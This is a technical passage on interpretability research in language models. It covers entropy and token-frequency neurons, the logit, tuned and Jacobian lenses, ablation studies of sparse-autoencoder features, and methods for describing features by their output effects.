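If every later layer cancels a tenth of what it receives along d, a feature with 12 layers after it keeps 28% of its direct effect, and one with two layers after it keeps 81%. Later layers can also add to the effect, as when the Texas features in the Dallas example activate "say Austin" features.

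The gap between direct and total effect doesn't have to shrink steadily with depth, because one layer that responds strongly can matter more than ten that respond weakly. The MLPs in the final layers write especially large vectors, so the logit weights of a feature just before them could still be misleading. This includes features in the last layer's attention output, since that layer's MLP comes after it.

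### Why the final normalisation matters

After the last MLP, only the normalisation and the unembedding remain. With x as the final stream and s as the number the normalisation divides by, the difference between the logits of tokens a and b is:

x · (u_a − u_b) / s

Consider a feature whose decoder vector has the same dot product with every token's unembedding column. It leaves the numerator unchanged for every pair of tokens, so its logit weights suggest that it does nothing. But it still changes the length of x, and therefore s. For RMSNorm in a model with D dimensions:

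new s² = s² + (2z x · d + z²‖d‖²) / D

If z d is perpendicular to x and a tenth as long, s rises by 0.5%, so treating s as fixed works for most features. If z d is as long as x, s rises by 41%. This shrinks all differences between logits by the same factor, so a token that led its only rival by 3 logits leads by 2.1, and its probability falls from 95% to 89%. The order of the tokens stays the same, apart from a possible small effect of LayerNorm's learned shift, which the model adds after dividing by s.

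### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium that seems to work this way. Neuron 945 has the 15th largest weights in the model, yet its logit weights vary less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron. Weight decay would probably have shrunk such large weights during training if they did nothing useful.

The proposed mechanism has four steps:

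1. The neuron writes a large vector that is almost perpendicular to the differences between tokens' unembedding columns.
2. The residual stream becomes longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number.
3. The parts of the stream that distinguish one token from another become smaller.
4. The logits move closer together, which raises the entropy of the prediction without favouring any particular token.

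To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at various values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher activations greatly increased the divisor and the entropy but barely changed the rank of the correct next token. Neuron 2882 in the previous layer has output weights that point in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.886), and raising its activation lowered the divisor and the entropy.

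Fixing a neuron's activation shows what the neuron can do, but not what it does on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also saw cases where a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered the entropy.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the effect depends on the normalisation. They replaced a last-layer neuron's activation with its average and recorded the absolute change in loss, first letting the normalisation's divisor change and then keeping it at its original value. In GPT-2 small, the two results were about the same for 100 random neurons, but keeping the divisor fixed removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons.

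They also explained how a large vector can have so little direct effect on the logits. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix divides GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream into 768 perpendicular directions and gives each a number for how strongly it affects the logits. This number is close to zero for about a dozen directions, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into these.

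Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in all the model families they examined, but their strength varied. The normalisation accounts for around 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout may be part of the reason, since a version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout had weaker unembedding directions than one trained without it, especially among the ten or so weakest.

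On ordinary text, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 small's last layer slightly raises the loss when the model is right and lowers it considerably when the model is confidently wrong. This is the same trade-off as in the calibration argument for suppression, except that the neuron reduces confidence in whichever token the model favours.

The neuron is also active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, they limited the neuron's activation to its average over the first 100 tokens, and entropy fell by up to 70%. When they disabled three of the attention heads that copy what followed a token's earlier occurrence, by making them attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level before the repeat.

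Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as hedging. But the repeats in their test sequences never break off, so lower confidence mostly makes the predictions worse. Hedging would help only in texts where a repeated passage sometimes continues differently. They found similar results for natural repeats, which strengthens the evidence for a connection to repetition but doesn't show that the neuron reduces confidence by the right amount.

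### Token frequency neurons

Some other last-layer neurons shift the whole prediction according to how common each token is. If f(w) is the share of the training text made up of token w, and a neuron adds α log f(w) to each logit, then:

new P(w) is proportional to P(w) × f(w)^α

If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, α = 0.1 doubles its odds relative to the rarer token, and α = −0.1 halves them.

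Stolfo and colleagues looked for these neurons in Pythia 410M because its training data was public, so they could count the tokens. They replaced each last-layer neuron's activation with its average, then repeated this while holding fixed the component of the logits that follows log frequency. For some neurons, holding that component fixed removed a substantial part of the effect on the loss. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B.

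When the model is uncertain, its predictions tend to be closer to the overall token frequencies. Neuron 417 in Pythia 410M's last layer moves the prediction towards these frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, although one might expect the opposite. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, and that the neuron corrects this.

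This effect appears in the logit weights, unlike that of an entropy neuron, but a reader who looks only at the ten highest-weighted tokens can miss it. For neuron 417, those might be unrelated rare tokens. Some of the upper-layer neurons that Geva and colleagues described as promoting rare tokens may be of this kind.

### The same roles in a dictionary

Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons rather than dictionary features because earlier work had found neurons that affect entropy. Sun and colleagues include entropy regulation among the roles of the frequently active features they studied, so some dictionaries contain features with a related role.

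A feature that acts like an entropy neuron would have nearly equal logit weights on all tokens, so its list of promoted tokens would probably be meaningless. To find such features, researchers could measure how much of each feature's decoder vector lies in the unembedding's weakest directions, then ablate the feature with and without holding the normalization divisor fixed.

The obvious test for a token frequency feature is to correlate its logit weights with log token frequency. As with the enrichment test, random vectors would be a useful comparison, because the unembedding columns may themselves vary with frequency.

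### Why the logit lens can misread earlier layers

The original logit lens skips the later layers, which amounts to treating everything they add as zero. Belrose and colleagues describe two problems with this.

The first is that the later layers' average contribution may be far from zero. A model can rely on this contribution as a constant, so leaving it out biases the lens toward some tokens regardless of the input. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared them with the average final prediction. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by only 0.0068 bits.

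The second problem is that layers can represent the same information in different directions. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of the residual stream's dimensions changes gradually with depth, and often sharply at the last layer. The unembedding fits the final layer's directions, so applying it to a vector from an earlier layer can give misleading results. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token in more than half the layers is often the current token rather than a plausible next token.

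Only the second problem affects a feature's logit weights. The missing constant is the same whether or not the feature is active, so it cancels when we ask what the feature changes.

### What the tuned lens corrects

Belrose and colleagues' solution is the tuned lens, which learns a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

Training the tuned lens adjusts A and b to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, while the model stays frozen. The vector b makes up for the missing constant, and A converts the layer's directions into those of the final layer. The tuned lens has much less bias than the logit lens and predicts the next token better.

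Belrose et al. tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions that most affect the lens's output, then removed each one from the model's residual stream. Directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most important directions with values from another text. The model's prediction tended to change in the same way as the lens's. This agreement was stronger in later layers, and somewhat stronger than with the logit lens.

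For a feature, the vector b cancels, and the corrected logit weights are the dot products of A d with the unembedding columns. This correction could change the weights less than the tuned lens's better predictions suggest. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model, nearly all of the difference from the logit lens came from b, while A changed very little. A feature in those layers would therefore have almost the same logit weights with or without the correction.

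The tuned lens also learns which directions predict the output, whether or not they cause it. On a prompt that requires Claude to identify Mars before giving its colour, the tuned lens's top token is "red" from 38% of the way through the model, and "Mars" appears only at lower ranks. A direction could therefore receive high corrected weights on tokens that often accompany it, even if it does not promote them.

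### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced a lens that does include indirect effects. The Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer k and position t changes the final stream at position t′, then averages this over positions and texts:

J_k = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_k(t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and 1,000 texts

Each derivative includes the direct path and all the paths through later layers. The lens multiplies a vector by J_k and then applies the normalisation and unembedding as usual. Setting J_k to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. For a feature with decoder vector d, the new weight on token w is:

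(J_k d) · u_w

In the last few layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the three lenses' vectors for each token point in almost the same direction, and the lenses nearly always give the same top token. This supports using ordinary logit weights for features in these layers. The lenses differ much more in earlier layers. On the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens shows "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, whereas the logit lens gives unrelated fragments below 58% of the model's depth.

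The Jacobian lens also seems to find directions that matter more to the model's computation. On prompts that need several steps, the researchers removed each lens's direction for an intermediate answer, such as "Mars". Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing either of the other two. But the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network.

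Another experiment suggests where indirect effects are large. The researchers fed single directions into the next MLP and measured the length of its output, relative to the output for random directions. In the middle of the model, the Jacobian lens's directions for tokens produced outputs up to about ten times as long, but this ratio fell again in the final layers. Neurons' output weights in the middle of the model produced outputs about as long as those for random directions. The SAE features whose decoder vectors aligned best with the lens's directions also produced the largest outputs. These results are only a rough guide to the actual indirect effects, because an MLP may respond differently to a direction on its own than to the same direction in a full residual stream.

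The lens is an imperfect measure of a feature's total effect on the next token because it averages over the current position and all later ones. A word can score high because the model is likely to use it several tokens later. The researchers also tried a version restricted to the current position, which suits output features better. Averaging over texts can also hide an effect. If a feature raises a token's logit by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, its average effect is zero.

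The version they used for most experiments also stops just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise. This leaves out the last layer's response, even though suppression neurons are most common near the end of the models where researchers have counted them. Because the derivatives stop before the final normalisation, the weights still don't show an entropy neuron's effect.

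### Self-repair and ablation scores

When researchers ablate a component, later components sometimes compensate for part of the loss, which is known as self-repair. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logits of year tokens, and a later suppression feature, which is more active when year tokens are more probable, lowers them by 0.9. If ablating the first feature reduces this suppression to 0.3, the logits fall by a total of 1.4, so the ablation score is smaller than the direct effect of 2.

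Self-repair can occur without a component dedicated to repairing damage. *Copy Suppression* explains that when researchers ablate a head that copies a token, a later suppressing head has less to suppress. The paper attributes 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons could similarly help explain the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues observed in MLP layers in 2023.

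The normalisation can also compensate. Suppose the correct token leads by 5 logits, and a feature contributes 2 of them. Ablating the feature leaves a lead of 3, but if the residual stream vector also becomes shorter and the divisor falls by 10%, the lead is 3.3. The measured loss is then 1.7 instead of 2, although no later layer has changed its output.

A small change in probability can also look like self-repair when no other component has compensated. If two features each add 4 logits to a token's lead over the only competing token, ablating one reduces the token's probability only from 99.97% to 98.2%. Measuring the change in logits avoids this mistake because the lead still falls from 8 to 4.

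A low ablation score therefore doesn't show that a feature has no direct effect. Researchers can measure the direct effect by ablating the feature while holding the outputs of all later layers and the normalisation divisor at their original values, and the total effect by ablating it while letting them change. For a feature in the last MLP, any difference between the two effects comes from the normalisation alone.

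## Where output features lie and what ablating them does

Liu and Deng used their three measures of coherence to test whether a feature's most promoted tokens belong together. They applied the measures to residual-stream SAEs from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, covering every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each layer, they calculated the share of features that pass all three.

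### Depth profiles in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1

In both Gemma-2 models, this share is high in the first layers, falls towards the middle and rises again towards the end. Its mean over all layers is 24.0% in the 2B model and 25.6% in the 9B model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it starts near zero and climbs steadily to over 50% at the last layer. The late rise in all three models agrees with the neuron counts, in which prediction neurons become common after the middle of the network.

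Liu and Deng ran the same test on the input side by multiplying each encoder vector by the embedding matrix, which indicates which current tokens activate the feature. In Gemma, the share of features that pass follows nearly the same U shape. In Llama, the share is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. Llama's early features therefore seem to recognise particular tokens, and its late features seem to promote them. Around layer 11, fewer than 1% of features pass either test.

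### Why early features in a tied model can look like output features

Gemma-2 has tied embeddings and Llama-3.1-8B does not, which may explain the difference in the early layers. In those layers, the residual stream still consists largely of the current token's embedding, so an SAE needs features that reconstruct it. In a tied model, a feature that only represents that the current token is " hair" also has high logit weights on " hair" and similar tokens such as " hairs", so its list of promoted tokens looks coherent.

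In an untied model, the same feature would probably have an incoherent list, because the embedding and the unembedding column of " hair" need not be similar. Only the input-side test would detect the feature, as in Llama.

Lopardo and colleagues found that a tied embedding matrix resembles the unembedding of a comparable untied model more than its embedding, because gradients from the output dominate early in training. In a tied model, even the vectors that mark the current token are therefore shaped mainly by next-token prediction.

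Interventions on Gemma-2 support this explanation. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features per layer from both Gemma-2 models and listed the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights for each. They then gave each feature two scores:

- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on its list.
- The output score measures how much the probability of the best-ranked token on the list rises, with an adjustment for its rank, when they strongly activate the feature after the words "In my experience,".

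In the first half of the network, input scores tend to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses, and in between, both scores are low. For example, one feature in layer 8 has high logit weights on forms of "primary" and an input score of 0.82, but an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the text had just said "primary".

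The left arm of the U in Gemma therefore probably consists mostly of features that identify the current token. Their logit weights still correctly describe the direct path, which pushes the model towards repeating that token. But whatever remains of this push at the end of the network is usually too small to show in the probabilities.

Early features can still affect the output in other ways. In *From Input to Output* (2026), an AI agent wrote descriptions of features and refined them over several rounds. Its first descriptions of output effects scored 0.23 at layer 0 and 0.47 at layer 24, but after refinement both scores were about 0.7. This suggests that the effects of early features are harder to identify rather than absent.

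In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use a transcoder's weights to find tokens that might activate a feature, then run each token through the model and keep only those that do. If the same check showed that most tokens promoted by Gemma's early-layer features also activate those features, it would confirm that the lists of promoted tokens reflect the input.

Tied embeddings may not be the whole explanation, because Gemma Scope and Llama Scope also differ in dictionary size and training method. A cleaner test would train the same kind of SAE on two versions of one model that differ only in whether the embeddings are tied.

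### What the percentages mean

The percentages depend on Liu and Deng's thresholds, which are the medians of three measures at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. Half of that layer's features therefore pass each threshold, so at most 50% can pass all three, and 12.5% would if the measures were independent. This would be true even if no feature in the layer promoted a meaningful set of tokens, so a mean of 25% doesn't imply that a quarter of Gemma's features are output features.

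Liu and Deng also tried stricter and looser thresholds from the same layer. The table shows the mean share of features that pass.

| Threshold | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile (loose) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 50th percentile | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 75th percentile (strict) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The percentages change a lot with the threshold, but the ranking of the layers hardly changes. Its rank correlation with the original profile is at least 0.95 for every threshold tested in this range. The shapes of the profiles are therefore much more reliable than the percentages. Comparing percentages between models is also risky, because each model has its own thresholds.

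Golimblevskaia and colleagues set a threshold without a reference layer. They count a GPT-2 feature as promoting a token if the token's logit weight is more than 4 standard deviations above the mean. If the weights were normally distributed, only one or two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would pass by chance.

To check their classification, Liu and Deng showed each feature's five most promoted tokens to another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and asked it whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers matched the classification about 91% of the time, but they tested only features that pass all three measures or fail all three, which leaves out the hardest cases. They also instructed the model to reject lists dominated by punctuation and lists whose tokens share only a few letters. A feature that promotes closing brackets or tokens without a leading space would probably count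 as incoherent, although its effect on the output is clear. The depth profiles therefore mainly describe features that promote one word or a family of related words.

### Ablating features with coherent promoted tokens

Liu and Deng next tested whether these features change the models' output. They chose eight layers from each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and sampled 100 features per layer that pass all three measures. For each feature, they took the text that activates it most and cut the text off at the token where the activation peaks. They then set the feature to zero and recorded the absolute change in the logit of its most promoted token.

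For comparison, they ablated a feature that fails all three measures, is active at the same position and has a decoder vector of almost the same length. They found such a match for 83 to 99 of the 100 features in each Gemma layer, and for 51 to 92 in each Llama layer.

The coherent feature caused the larger change in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits for coherent features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for their partners. In Gemma, the median for coherent features was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40. In Llama, it rose from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30.

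These large effects show that late features with coherent lists can strongly affect the tokens on those lists. The comparison with the incoherent partners is less informative, because Liu and Deng scored both ablations on the coherent feature's top token. They did not choose the partner for any connection to that token, so its logit weight for the token is probably close to zero. An incoherent feature might change its own top token just as much. Testing whether coherence matters would require scoring each feature on its own top token.

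The two ablations probably also remove vectors of different sizes, because Liu and Deng matched the features' decoder vector lengths but not their activations. The coherent feature is ablated where its activation peaks, while its partner only has to be active at that position. In Gemma, the matching may not have excluded any features, since Cho, Wu and colleagues indicate in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that Gemma Scope's decoder vectors all have length 1. A difference in activation could also explain why ablating the coherent features changed the whole output distribution much more, with a median KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.38, compared with at most 0.005 for the partners.

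The results for Gemma's early layers are compatible with features that only identify the current token. Ablating such a feature removes its direct push towards repeating the token, but also leaves later layers with less to cancel, so the token's logit could rise or fall. The absolute change doesn't show which happened. The change may also matter little, because the current token rarely comes next. If its probability is 0.01%, a rise of 1.4 logits only brings it to 0.04%.

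### Output-aligned features and the next layer's attention

A feature can also affect the output by changing what the next layer attends to. An attention head decides how much one position attends to another by comparing a query vector from the first with a key vector from the second. Liu and Deng multiplied every decoder vector by the head's query and key matrices, which gives a score for each pair of features:

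s(i, j) = q_i · k_j / square root of the head's dimension

q_i is the query that feature i produces, and k_j is the key that feature j produces. For each feature, they added up the ten highest scores in every head, once with the feature as the query and once with it as the key.

Features with coherent promoted tokens tend to have lower totals than other features in the Gemma models and from layer 12 onwards in Llama. The two groups overlap a lot, but far fewer of the coherent features are among those with the highest totals. In Llama's early layers, however, features that recognise input tokens can have higher totals than the rest. Liu and Deng suggest that recognising tokens and encoding them for later layers relies heavily on attention.

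If output features do influence attention less, their logit weights will capture more of their total effect. But the totals are a weak measure of influence because, as with logits, only the differences between a query's scores matter. A feature's total can be lower without changing what the head attends to. Liu and Deng use this argument themselves to explain why Llama's scores are almost all negative.

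They also ablated features to test their effect on attention, but chose those features by a different criterion. Some features, which they call query specialists, give over 95% of a head's attention to ten keys when all the features in the dictionary compete for it. Ablating a query specialist changed the head's attention by a median KL divergence of 0.010 to 0.246, compared with at most 0.002 for matched features. A similar comparison between features with and without coherent promoted tokens would show whether output features affect attention less.

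### Ablating single-token features

Cho and colleagues ran ablations on a much larger scale, but only on single-token features. They define these as features whose activation is dominated by one token and its variants, but they selected features for the ablations by their decoder vectors. They measured the cosine similarity between each decoder vector and every token's input embedding, then kept a feature if its highest similarity was above 0.2 and the lead over the second-highest reached the layer's 99th percentile. At most about 1% of a layer's features could therefore qualify.

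They ran the models on 4,096 passages of web text, ablated each feature wherever it was active, and averaged the change in its token's logit. Unlike Liu and Deng, they kept the sign of each change. The controls were randomly chosen features from the same SAE with a similar average activation.

The experiments covered every layer in seven combinations of model and dictionary, or 208 layer conditions. In 178 of them, ablating single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the controls, after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 30 conditions without a significant result, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest of the models with full coverage.

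Many of these effects are tiny. The median change for Gemma Scope features in Gemma-2-2B was −0.0024, which lowers the token's odds by about 0.2%. At layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, the mean change was −0.40, whereas Liu and Deng measured a median absolute change of 7.1 at the same layer. The two studies selected different features and used different statistics, but much of the gap probably arises because Liu and Deng used only the text on which each feature is most active, which is a poor guide to the feature's usual effect.

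Cho and colleagues also compared single-token features with the other features most closely aligned with the same embedding, because random controls have no special connection to the token. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers. But close matches were rare, and the aligned controls sometimes had large effects too. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the mean change was −1.9 for single-token features and −1.3 for the controls.

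### Early and late ablations

Cho and colleagues report that ablating features in late layers changes the token's final logit more than ablating features in early layers, but disturbs later layers less. The table compares the first and last quarters of the layers in two models. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token.

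| Model and dictionary | Mean logit change, first quarter | Mean logit change, last quarter | Late change relative to early | Early disturbance relative to late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 30 times | 16 times |
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 13 times | 7 times |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 3 times | 7 times |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 4 times | 4 times |

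The size of the late increase varies greatly between the two models. The last column uses logit lens readings at the layers after the ablated one, and much of the difference between early and late ablations may come from how many of these layers there are. Both models have 26 layers, so a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it on average, and one in the last quarter has about three. If ablation disturbed each later layer equally, the total would be about seven times as large for early ablations as for late ones.

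In Llama-3.1-8B, the trend in the logit is reversed. The mean change is −1.83 at layer 1 and −0.11 at layer 30, and the only qualifying feature in the last layer has no measurable effect.

The selection method may explain the reversal. Models such as Gemma use the same embeddings for input and output, so a decoder vector that aligns with a token's input embedding also promotes that token. The method can therefore pick up output features in late layers. One example is a Gemma Scope feature for "al" in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia labels it "the word et", which suggests that it is active on "et" and promotes "al", as in "et al." Such a feature would not fit the definition, which requires a feature for "al" to be active on "al" and its variants.

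In Llama, the same method identifies features by their alignment with the input embedding instead of the unembedding. It finds 328 features at layer 1 but only 13 at layer 30, although Liu and Deng found that features with coherent promoted tokens are most common at the end of the network. The method probably misses most of Llama's late output features, so this drop is not good evidence against the trend in Gemma.

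### Differences between dictionary families

Cho and colleagues conclude that a single-token feature's effect depends more on the family of dictionaries it comes from than on the model's size. They base this partly on two measures that use the logit lens.

For the first, they checked whether ablating the features of a layer significantly changes the reading for their tokens in at least one later layer. This was so for 92% to 100% of layers with Gemma Scope and BatchTopK dictionaries, but for only about a third of layers with Llama Scope. The other measure, which they call recovery, is the share of features whose token stays within twice its original rank when the logit lens is applied at the ablated layer itself. Recovery was 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope in the Gemma-2 models and 96% to 98% for Llama Scope. Cho and colleagues infer that Llama Scope features are redundant, because other features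 make up for the missing one. (This differs from self-repair, since no later layer has had a chance to respond.)

However, they used Llama Scope only with Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, not with Gemma, so the difference could come from the models. Untied embeddings could produce high recovery in Llama without any redundancy, because the features are aligned with a token's input embedding while the logit lens uses its unembedding column. Removing such a feature may not change the token's rank much, even if nothing replaces it. Redundancy also fits poorly with the final logits, whose median change in Llama was −0.37, far larger than in any Gemma condition.

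Comparisons within one model are better evidence that the dictionary matters. Cho and colleagues found 627 cases in which a Gemma Scope feature and a BatchTopK feature represent the same token in the same layer of a Gemma model. Ablating the BatchTopK feature changed the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the Gemma Scope feature, and disturbed later layers nearly twice as much. For the token "al" in layer 22, ablation changed the logit by −2.72 with BatchTopK and −0.38 with Gemma Scope.

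How often the two families disagree also depends on the token. In Gemma-2-2B, they roughly agreed on how many later layers an ablation disturbs for 93% of pairs with code and mathematical tokens, such as "mathbf", but for only 29% of pairs with function words. Cho and colleagues suggest that several features can share the representation of a frequent word, so how much each contributes depends on the dictionary.

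The number of active features is one possible cause. In TopK dictionaries for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the mean logit change was −0.152 with 25 active features and −0.036 with 100, possibly because each feature accounts for a larger share of the activation when fewer are active. But in JumpReLU dictionaries, the change was about −0.04 at all three sparsity levels.

Cho and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of the activation function by comparing TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries of the same size at this layer. For 142 matched tokens, ablating JumpReLU features changed the token's rank by 311 places, compared with 200 for TopK features. This is the opposite of the earlier comparison, in which BatchTopK features had larger effects than Gemma Scope's JumpReLU features, so they suspect that other aspects of training are responsible. But the result depends on the measure, because ablating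 features from the TopK dictionaries with 25 to 75 active features caused larger mean changes in the logit than ablating features from any of the JumpReLU dictionaries.

### From single tokens to sets of tokens

Features that promote a set of tokens would mostly fail the selection test of Cho and colleagues, which excludes features whose top token is barely ahead of the second. The test would exclude a feature that raises more than 100 year tokens by similar amounts, as well as features that promote closing brackets or all tokens without a leading space. Evidence that single-token features promote their token therefore doesn't show that these broader features work as their logit weights suggest.

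The effect of a broader feature is also harder to measure with a single token. Liu and Deng record the change in one token's logit, as do Cho and colleagues, but this doesn't show whether the other members of a set move with it. For a feature that promotes years, one would need to measure both the odds of any year against all other tokens and the odds of one year against another. If the logit weights are a good guide, ablating the feature should lower the odds of a year but hardly change the relative odds of different years.

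## Describing a feature by its effect or by the text that activates it

A dictionary can have hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. In the standard method, they collect texts that strongly activate a feature and ask the model what the texts have in common. This gives an input description, such as "active on the names of rivers". An output description describes the feature's effect on the prediction, such as "makes years more likely as the next token".

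### The case for output descriptions

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source labelling program called Delphi and found features that the standard method describes badly. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, makes the model write words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, except that such words are likely to come next. When another language model used a description based on those texts to tell activating texts from other texts, it scored only 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5.

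Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one that causes a property of the model's output that people can easily explain in words. They give two reasons for describing such features by their effect. First, the effect is simpler. Predicting when the reputation feature is active requires working out when a word about reputation is likely to come next, which takes the model 32 layers of computation. This prediction gets harder as models become more capable, but the list of promoted words may stay just as easy to read. Second, people who want to change a model's behaviour need to know what a feature causes, and they can't learn that from its correlation with certain texts.

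A feature in the last layer has no later layers to act through, so its effect on the logits is nearly all there is to describe. A feature in the middle of the network may act mostly through later layers.

Input descriptions can be most misleading for suppression features. Suppose two late features activate on the same texts, at positions where a year is plausible, but one raises the logits of years and the other lowers them. Because a year would come next in many of those texts, a labelling model would probably label both features as predicting years, although the sign of their logit weights distinguishes them.

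### A year feature described both ways

Take again the invented late-layer feature that adds 2 to the logit of every year token. Suppose its strongest activations come at the end of "The bridge opened in", "Copyright ©", "(Smith and Jones," and "in the summer of". We could describe it in two ways:

- **Input:** active on prepositions, commas and copyright signs in statements about events and publications.
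- **Output:** makes every year more likely as the next token, without favouring any particular year.

The table shows what a reader with only one of these descriptions would expect.

| Situation | Using the input description | Using the output description |
|---|---|---|
| The text is "The library opened in" | The feature is active | It is probably active, because a year is plausible |
| The text is "a bottle of Rioja from" | Unclear | It is probably active, because a vintage is plausible |
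| Someone removes the feature after "The library opened in" | No expectation | The odds of a year fall by a factor of 7.4, and the odds of 1998 against 2004 stay the same |
| Someone adds the feature after "My favourite colour is" | Perhaps more text about events | Years gain probability, but only from, say, 0.01% to 0.07% |
| Another feature promotes years only in citations | The two features differ | The two features are the same |

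The output description lets us predict the feature's activity in the wine bottle example only if we assume that training made the feature active where years are plausible. That assumption is reasonable for a feature that promotes years. But a feature that suppresses years should be active where the rest of the model makes them too likely, and we can't tell from its output description where that happens.

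A much better input description is "active when the next token is likely to be a year", which is short and covers the bridge, the copyright line and the wine. To find it, a labelling model has to consider what could follow each text instead of what the texts contain. So part of the apparent advantage of output descriptions comes from referring to the next token, which an input description could also do. But this description would fit a feature that suppresses years equally well, so it can't replace a statement of the effect.

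### Comparing descriptions from texts and from tokens

Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of information for the labelling model:

- MaxAct uses the texts that activate the feature most strongly.
- VocabProj uses the 50 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 50 with the lowest.
- TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random passages with and without the feature fixed at a high value, then uses the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most. Unlike VocabProj, it includes the response of later layers.

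They also combined the three, either by giving the labelling model all the raw data at once or by joining the finished descriptions.

For the input test, another language model uses a description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's mean activation is higher on the first five. It fails if the feature is inactive on all ten, so a useless description should pass less than half the time.

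For the output test, the researchers hold the feature at a fixed value while the model under study continues openings such as "I think". They use two positive and two negative values, and do the same with two random features. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then chooses which of the three sets of texts matches the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested about 12,000 features and neurons from every layer of four models. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test.

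| Description | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | Gemma-2-2B, MLP | Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 57 / 49 | 50 / 35 | 30 / 72 | 86 / 37 |
| VocabProj | 50 / 57 | 21 / 37 | 18 / 64 | 71 / 46 |
| TokenChange | 45 / 55 | 22 / 40 | 21 / 72 | 74 / 44 |
| All three, raw data | 67 / 65 | 56 / 49 | 36 / 71 | 86 / 42 |
| All three, joined descriptions | 58 / 67 | 32 / 50 | 29 / 75 | 85 / 45 |

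MaxAct beats the two token-based methods on the input test in every column. On the output test, the token-based methods beat MaxAct by about 2 to 9 points for Gemma and for Llama's neurons. The paper states that this holds for all models and feature types, but it doesn't hold for Llama's residual stream, where MaxAct beats VocabProj by 8 points and ties with TokenChange. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, the three methods score about the same on the output test.

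Combining methods gives a clearer gain. For Gemma's residual stream, giving the labelling model all the raw data improves on the best single method by about 10 points on the input test and 8 on the output test. Joining the methods' descriptions tends to do a little better on the output test but much worse on the input test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more informative text helps a model write an activating sentence, while a short description is easier for a judge to match.

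These figures are averages over all layers, so they probably understate how well VocabProj works for late features. Its output scores improve with depth, as we would expect if the logit weights don't capture much of what early features do.

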